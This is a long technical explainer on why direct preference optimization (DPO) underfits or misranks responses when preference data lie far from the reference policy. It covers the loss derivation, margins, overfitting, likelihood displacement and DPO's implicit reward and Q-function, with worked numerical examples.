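# Why DPO underfits when preference data is far from the reference policy

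## How DPO learns from preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO measures every change against a frozen copy of the starting model. When the pairs come from a source unlike that model, training can reach a low loss and still produce a model that ranks the responses wrongly or writes poor ones.

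### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Whole responses have tiny probabilities (a hundred tokens at one half each give about 10⁻³⁰), so the calculations use natural logarithms. Differences between these logarithms are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means that one probability is about 2.72 times the other.

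After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning. They collect good responses to many prompts and train the model to imitate them by raising their probability. This method can't use information about which of two responses is better, even though people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). One widely used dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each ends with two responses and a label for the one that a human preferred.

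Training on such labels requires some assumption about how labellers choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

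If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 in reward raises a response's chance to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, and this property makes DPO possible.

### The two-stage method: a reward model, then PPO

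Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs had two stages after supervised fine-tuning. In the first, developers train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They typically start from the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that produces the score. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

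averaged over the pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The finished network can score any response, including responses that no labeller has seen.

In the second stage the language model itself changes. The aim is a policy $\pi_\theta$ that earns high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

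$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how much the trained model's distribution differs from the reference policy's. One can estimate it by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over them. It is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained model writes more of what the reference policy would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without a penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring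 answers.

Developers have usually optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO subtracts the KL penalty and compares the result with the prediction of a value function, another network that estimates future reward from a partly written response. Tokens that led to more reward than predicted become more likely, and PPO limits how much a single update can change their probabilities. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), PPO keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two. PPO also has to generate new text throughout training, which is slow.

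### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. For a single prompt, and for any reward function $r$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

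$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This already looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution, since its values do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing by their sum repairs that. Call the sum $Z(x)$ and the repaired distribution $\pi^*$:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

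We now minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$ over $\pi$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because it depends on both the reference probabilities and the rewards, it need not rank responses by reward. Suppose only two responses exist, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1. With beta at 0.5, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45, so the worse response is still slightly more likely. With beta at 0.1, the better response gets more than 99.9 per cent.

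Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward yields

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \ell^*(x,y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\ell^*$ is the log-ratio of a response, the number of nats by which the optimal policy makes it more probable than the reference policy does. The troublesome term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels:

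$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell^*(x,y_1) - \beta\, \ell^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

What remains contains two policies and no reward model. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and looks for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most likely. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, \ell_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

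Here $\ell_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with the trained policy in place of the optimal one. The quantity $\beta\, \ell_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of a response, and it replaces the reward model's score in the earlier loss. Lambert, in his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, thinks people often misread this point. At its core, DPO fits a reward model that takes the form of a policy, although it looks like direct training of a policy.

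Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in principle, this form does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, however small, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, apart from an added amount that depends only on the prompt. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions.

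### Three margins and the gradient

The loss becomes easier to read after regrouping its four log-probabilities by model. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, write it with two margins:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

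The policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ is positive when the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. The reference margin $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference policy, and it is negative when the reference policy favours the rejected response. It never changes during training, so developers can compute it once for the whole dataset and then unload the reference model, a saving that Lambert recommends. The relative margin is the policy margin minus the reference margin, and the loss depends on nothing else:

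$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of this loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \;\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the step, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. But the loss depends only on the difference between them, so it can decrease even when both probabilities fall, if the rejected response's falls faster. Lambert describes this as common in practice.

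The sigmoid in front of the bracket is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit rewards. At the first step, the trained model and the reference policy are the same, so the relative margin is zero and every pair has weight one half, regardless of how well the reference policy ranks it. The weight then rises towards 1 if the relative margin turns negative and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found this weight essential. When they raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into one repeated word.

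Beta appears twice in the gradient. It scales the step, and it also multiplies the relative margin inside the sigmoid, which sets how large that margin must become before the weight fades. The weight drops to 0.1 when beta times the relative margin reaches 2.2. That takes a margin of 22 nats at a beta of 0.1 (the default of Rafailov and colleagues) and 4.4 nats at 0.5 (their setting for summarization). A small beta therefore lets the model move much further from the reference policy before a pair's weight fades.

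Published values of beta are not always directly comparable. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal, so a larger number means stronger pressure from the preferences. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on two open Swiss models, Xu, Turki and colleagues set beta to 25 in one training stage and 0.1 in another. The stage with 25 used a variant of the loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the response, which makes the margins much smaller.

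### One pair in numbers

In the example below, the reference policy favours the rejected response by 3 nats, and training has moved the model part of the way towards favouring the chosen response. The margins come from Yuan and colleagues, but the log-probabilities are invented to match them.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −60.0 | −57.0 | −3.0 |
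| Log-probability under the trained model | −58.5 | −57.5 | −1.0 |
| Change since the start of training | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

The last row holds the log-ratios, and its final entry is the relative margin, −1 − (−3) = 2. With beta at 1, the implicit rewards equal the log-ratios, 1.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. The implied probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$. The loss is $-\log 0.881 \approx 0.127$, and the gradient weight is $1 - 0.881 = 0.119$.

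At the start of training, the same pair had a relative margin of 0, a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and a weight of 0.5. The loss has since fallen by more than four fifths and the weight by about three quarters, but the policy margin is still −1, so the trained model gives the rejected response 2.72 times the probability of the chosen one.

With a smaller beta of 0.1, the same log-probabilities give a loss of 0.598 and a weight of 0.450, so the pair still counts almost as much as it did at the start. But each step is shorter, because beta also multiplies the whole gradient. The product of beta and the weight is 0.045, compared with 0.119 when beta is 1.

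### Where the pairs come from

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO in two steps. The first is to sample two responses to each prompt from the reference policy and have people label them, and the second is to minimize the loss on the resulting dataset. Data is on-policy if the responses are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. These preference pairs start on-policy, because the model is identical to the reference policy when training begins, and become increasingly off-policy as the model changes.

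"Direct Preference Optimization" notes that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets than collect new labels. It recommends using the model that wrote a dataset's responses as the reference policy if that model is available. If not, it recommends fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses to bring the reference policy closer to the data.

The experiments in the DPO paper used preference data from several sources. For film reviews, the pairs came from the reference policy itself, a model that had just been fine-tuned. It generated four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and a sentiment classifier labelled the pairs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, the data were human labels on the output of a different model with similar training. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries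 beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's dataset, whose responses came from an unknown model, so the reference policy was a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. These results support DPO when the data come from the reference policy or a similar model, but they are weaker evidence for pairs from a distant source.

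Many public preference datasets contain responses written by other models. UltraFeedback, for instance, has about 64,000 prompts with responses from a variety of language models and ratings by GPT-4. A developer who trains a new model on it is using text that the new model might almost never produce. The derivation of the DPO loss still holds, since the Bradley-Terry equation applies to any two responses, whoever wrote them. But the original objective averages over the trained model's own responses, while the DPO loss averages over the dataset. A response that isn't in any pair has no term in the loss, so its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other responses.

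Both kinds of data are in use today. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For their reasoning model, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Xu and colleagues ran DPO after reinforcement learning and drew the pairs for their smaller model from that model itself. *Ministral 3* (2026) also uses DPO on newly sampled pairs as the last training stage for both its instruction-following and its reasoning models. OpenAI offers DPO to customers as a fine-tuning service.

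## What "far from the reference" and "underfitting" mean

Preference pairs can be far from the reference policy by one measure and close to it by another. "Underfitting" is just as ambiguous, because a model can fit the labels in a dataset too closely and still rank the responses in the wrong order.

### Four measures of distance

The most direct measure of distance from the reference is the probability that the reference policy gives to the two responses. *P²-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if this probability exceeds a small threshold. That works for short answers, but every extra token lowers the probability of a response, so a long one can fall below the threshold even if the reference policy generated it. It is fairer to compare a response with the reference policy's own responses of similar length. If those have an average log-probability of −100 nats, a response at −200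 is unusual.

The reference margin compares the two responses with each other. Suppose the reference policy assigns a log-probability of −200 nats to the chosen response and −205 to the rejected one. The margin is +5, so the policy ranks them correctly, but it would hardly ever write either. If the chosen response is at −20 and the rejected one at −17, both are plausible but the margin is −3. Negative margins are common. Yuan and colleagues computed margins for UltraFeedback with three reference policies built on Llama-3-8B, and about 45 per cent of the pairs had a negative margin even when the reference policy had already been through another kind of preference training.

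A density ratio is a policy's probability for a response divided by that response's probability under another distribution, often the one that produced the data. Theorists usually look at the ratio's largest value over all responses. Some proofs need a bound on this ratio for only one good policy, while the guarantees for DPO need one for every policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use this difference to motivate their method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

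KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so an extreme change to a rare response can barely affect it. Suppose the trained model gives a response a probability of one in a thousand and the reference policy gives it one in a billion. The ratio is a million, but if all other probabilities are only rescaled, the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.013 nats.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The penalty in the original objective, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the trained model's responses. If training eliminates a response that the reference policy generates half the time, and rescales the others, this penalty is 0.69 nats. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference policy's responses and is infinite in the same case.

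### Mismatch at the start and mismatch that grows

Pairs written by people or by another model can be far from the reference policy before training begins. Sometimes only one response in a pair is far from it. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2025), the chosen response is a known correct answer and the rejected response is a sample from the reference policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that the policy with the lowest DPO loss reweights the reference policy by the ratio of the chosen-response distribution to the rejected-response distribution. If the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, this ratio can reflect differences in style as well as in quality.

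In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) simulated an initial mismatch using a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Responses with a starting probability of 0.12 represented on-policy data, and those at 0.02 represented off-policy data. In their analysis, DPO's push to raise the chosen response's probability fades once the rejected response's probability nears zero. A rejected response that starts with a higher probability takes longer to reach that point, so the chosen response has more time to improve.

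Mismatch can also grow during training, because the model changes while the dataset stays fixed. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model, was trained for a thousand passes over 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The model became much less likely to write either the chosen or the rejected responses. Between the first pass and the last, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9.

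The KL penalty should limit this drift when rewards are finite. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the original objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. Its KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most the gain in expected reward divided by beta, a bound that *Style-Debiased DPO* relies on. But training on a finite set of labels can push DPO's implicit rewards towards infinity, which makes the bound useless.

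### Three senses of underfitting

In one sense, a model underfits a pair when it ranks the two responses wrongly, meaning that its policy margin is negative. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) distinguishes ranking accuracy from reward accuracy, which counts the pairs with a positive relative margin. The paper considers ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the trained policy, not from its ratio to the reference policy.

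Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference policy already ranks a pair correctly, a loss of 0.6 or less guarantees that the trained model does too. A loss of 0.6 is below $\log 2$, the loss at a relative margin of zero, so the relative margin must be positive. Adding it to a reference margin of zero or more gives a positive policy margin. If the reference margin is negative, the relative margin may be too small to offset it, and the trained model can still rank the pair incorrectly despite the low loss.

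*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general guarantee, but it covers reward accuracy, not how many rankings are right. If the average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$, reward accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of its best possible value. For example, if the excess is 0.02, reward accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below its best.

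**No better outputs.** The trained model's responses may earn no more reward, or win no more comparisons, than the reference policy's. This can happen even if the model ranks every pair correctly, because the responses in those pairs may be nothing like its own. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's response to a competitor's) rose together while the model was close to the reference policy, but went in opposite directions once it had moved too far away.

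Sometimes no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the preferences. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they should then prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 73 per cent, no set of scores matches all three, even though the labellers consistently rank A above B and B above C. Wills and colleagues distinguish this problem from limited model capacity and from a shortage of labels. A larger model can remove capacity error and more labels can reduce sampling error, but neither will make these preferences fit a single set of scores.

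*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a model with limited capacity that can learn the wrong preference order even from unlimited data, depending on how often each pair appears.

### Overfitting and unbounded implicit rewards

A well-known criticism of DPO is that it overfits. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) starts from a pair of responses on which 80 per cent of labellers would agree. A finite reward gap, $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, explains this level of agreement. But datasets often have only one label per pair, which makes the observed agreement 100 per cent. Even with three labels, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three favour the better response.

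When every label for a pair favours the same response, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the labels exactly only if the reward gap is infinite. The DPO loss on such a pair therefore keeps falling as the relative margin grows and never reaches a minimum. In the limit, the rejected response has zero probability, whatever beta is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this with three possible responses and one label per pair, all consistent with one ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response at every beta they tried.

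Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the relative margin a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO's target for the relative margin is 5 nats if beta is 0.1 and 1 nat if beta is 0.5. Exceeding the target raises the loss, so a large beta keeps the relative margin small. In the three-response experiment, IPO stayed close to the reference policy when beta was large.

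Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the two-stage method suffers less from the same labels because its reward model is "underfit". In theory the reward model's scores should also go to infinity, but regularization during training keeps them finite, which keeps the final policy near the reference policy. Underfitting is an advantage here, and DPO loses it by doing without the reward model.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) proves a broader result for the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. Every policy that minimizes the DPO loss then has an infinite relative margin on every pair. Beta can slow the margin's growth but can't make its limit finite. Some minimizing policies give almost no probability to the chosen responses and put nearly all of it on text that is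 in no pair.

Real networks share parameters between responses, and developers stop training long before the limit, so the theorem describes a tendency. But a model with billions of parameters, trained on one label per pair, comes fairly close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average policy margin grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats.

### Overfitting and underfitting the same pair

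DPO can overfit the label on a pair and underfit the preference behind it. Take the pair from the earlier worked example, with a reference margin of −3 and a beta of 1, and suppose that 80 per cent of labellers would prefer the chosen response. The dataset contains a single label. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the policy margin of the exact optimum when a share $\alpha$ of labellers prefers the chosen response, which in logarithms is

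$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For this pair it gives $-3 + 1.39 = -1.61$. The table follows the pair through training, with the optimum in the second row.

| Relative margin | Policy margin | Implied share preferring the chosen response | Loss on the recorded label | Expected loss on a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
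| 1.39 | −1.61 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2 | −1 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.649 |
| 4 | +1 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.818 |

Beyond a relative margin of 1.39, the loss on the recorded label keeps falling while the expected loss on a new label rises, which is ordinary overfitting. But the policy margin stays negative until the relative margin reaches 3. At a relative margin of 2, the model overestimates how strongly people prefer the chosen response and still ranks it below the rejected one. It ranks the pair correctly only when its implied share of labellers who prefer the chosen response exceeds 95 per cent.

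With a beta of 0.1, the conflict disappears. The optimum then has a relative margin of 13.9 and a policy margin of +10.9.

### Likelihood displacement

Overfitting concerns the size of the relative margin, whereas likelihood displacement concerns the log-probability of the chosen response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, say that displacement occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

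The simplest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" ran DPO on a single prompt, using models already fine-tuned to give the preferred one-word answer when asked whether they agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B, a small model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". In both cases the chosen answer was highly likely before DPO, so displacement does not require data far from the reference policy.

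In their analysis, the main cause is that the model represents the two responses similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. In 71.4 per cent of test pairs, the gradients of the two log-probabilities pointed in broadly the same direction, so a step that makes the rejected response less likely tends to do the same to the chosen one. The paper also reports displacement on held-out pairs, not just on training examples.

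*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For each of those responses, the penalty term is smallest when the trained probability is $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of the reference probability. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimum of the second objective gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. Training need not end there, but minimizing the DPO loss doesn't rule out this drop, because both objectives lead to the same loss.

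IPO doesn't solve the problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one drifts from the reference policy, and Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three responses in which IPO fits its one pair perfectly but the KL divergence is unbounded. An extra loss term that raises the chosen response's probability works better against displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed it.

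### Four hard cases

**The exact optimum ranks a pair wrongly.** In the second row of the table, a model that fits the objective exactly still underfits the human ranking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback pursue different objectives in such cases, because DPO's derivation assumes an optimal policy that ranks every pair as people do. This seems too strong. The derivation uses only the difference between two log-ratios, which can be positive while the policy margin is negative. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever a best-fitting reward function exists, with no condition on the reference margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also accept that reinforcement learning would favour the rejected response in this example.

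**The reference policy would almost never write the chosen response.** However improbable the response, its implicit reward starts at zero and the gradient weight starts at one half. The implicit reward becomes large only after the model has learned to write the response much more often than the reference policy does. This contradicts *P²-DPO*, which claims that the gradient vanishes for such a response because its implicit reward goes to infinity.

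A model may fit the preference data and still not generate the chosen responses. Suppose training raises the chosen response's log-probability from −200 to −180 nats and lowers the rejected one's from −205 to −230. With a beta of 0.1, the loss on this pair falls to 0.011, and the model ranks the two responses correctly. But if the model's own responses of that length average −100 nats, it will still practically never write the chosen one.

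**The two responses are the same.** Yang, Jiang and colleagues quote an UltraFeedback example in which both the chosen and the rejected answer read "Female." If they match token for token, every policy has a relative margin of zero and a loss of 0.693 on the pair. Chen and colleagues' definition of ranking accuracy counts the tie as correct, while Wills and colleagues' accuracy measure gives it half credit. No model can fit this label and there is nothing to learn from it, so the high loss comes from a fault in the data.

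*AudioLens* (2026) applies DPO to a model that groups speech recordings. The average policy margin started negative on both training and validation pairs, but soon became positive and kept rising on both. Meanwhile, the KL divergence from the reference policy grew smoothly to a moderate level. This is only one model on one task, but it shows that DPO can overcome an initial mismatch in the rankings without suddenly moving away from the reference policy.

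## What a separate reward model or value function would add

Reward models and value functions do different jobs, and DPO contains an implicit form of each. One common explanation for DPO's trouble with data far from the reference policy is that it can't extrapolate preferences beyond the labelled pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts DPO with a separate reward model, which can learn general preferences and apply them to unfamiliar data. DPO's reward is part of the policy. According to the survey, the policy overfits its pairs and so is likely to do badly on prompts unlike them. Another version of the explanation is that DPO lacks an explicit value function.

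### Reward model, value network and implicit reward

PPO uses the preference pairs only to train its reward model. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, PPO then trains the policy on that model's scores for newly generated responses. What the policy learns about responses outside the dataset therefore depends on how well the reward model extrapolates.

PPO's value network is trained to predict future reward from the reward model's scores and the KL penalty, so it adds no information about what people prefer. Its main use is to make the updates less noisy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, that the policy writes equally often, with rewards of 11 and 10. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a sample of A changes the logit of A (the raw score behind its probability) in proportion to 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of B changes it in proportion to 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The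 average is +0.25, which correctly favours A, but the individual updates are far from that average. If PPO first subtracts a predicted reward of 10.5, both samples give +0.25.

In the DPO derivation, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ could serve the same purpose for whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as a value function of the reference policy. Subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but leaving it out can make PPO's updates unstable. A learned value network can replace it but is hard to train, and some earlier work subtracted the reward of a human-written response instead. Adding either to DPO for this purpose is unnecessary because the term cancels within each preference pair.

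DPO's implicit reward can also score any response, labelled or not, but standard DPO training computes it only for the responses in the dataset.

A separate reward model would not correct every pair that the policy ranks wrongly. In the earlier example with a reference margin of −3 and a beta of 1, DPO's exact optimum ranked the pair wrongly. A perfect reward model would rank it correctly, but the policy that maximizes PPO's objective with that reward model is the same as DPO's exact optimum, so perfectly optimized PPO would also rank the pair wrongly.

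### DPO as a Q-function

The usual derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice, so it has nothing to say about the value of a half-written one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation one token at a time. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. A Q-function, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, gives the total future reward after writing that token, assuming that the optimal policy writes the rest and counting the cost of the KL penalty. The value function $V^*(s_t)$ gives the corresponding quantity before the choice of token. The optimal policy is then

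$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}$$

Language models already compute next-token probabilities in this form, by exponentiating the logit for each token in the vocabulary and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Any language model's logits, multiplied by beta, are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward.

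To find which reward, the paper uses the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The last term is zero once the response has ended. Substituting this into the formula for the policy gives the implicit reward of a single token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

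Summing this over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the response's total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share that prompt, so this term cancels too, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

A two-token example shows what the value terms do. Suppose each token is A or B, the reference policy picks each with probability 0.5, and beta is 1. The response AA has a reward of 2, and the other three responses have a reward of 0. The value is 0.95 at the start, 1.43 after a first A and 0 after a first B. The first A earns no reward by itself, but its implicit reward is 1.43 − 0.95 = 0.48 because it makes AA possible. The optimal policy therefore writes A first with probability 0.81. The second A has an implicit reward of 2 − 1.43 = 0.57.

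DPO therefore has an implicit value function. Two experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on summaries of Reddit posts suggest that it is useful. In the first, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The trained model's token-level rewards were low on the errors and about the same as before elsewhere, although its training labels had covered only whole summaries. The paper presents this result as an illustration, and it is based on only a few examples.

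The second experiment used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. Under the token-level interpretation, searching for a probable response under the DPO policy is equivalent to searching for a high-reward response using a value function. With five beams, the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries rose by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which the paper interprets as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

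The Q-function interpretation doesn't show that the values are right for unfamiliar responses. Any language model, even a badly trained one, is optimal for some reward function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned function comes to the true reward. They leave open whether DPO or a method with a separate reward model and a policy-improvement step works better.

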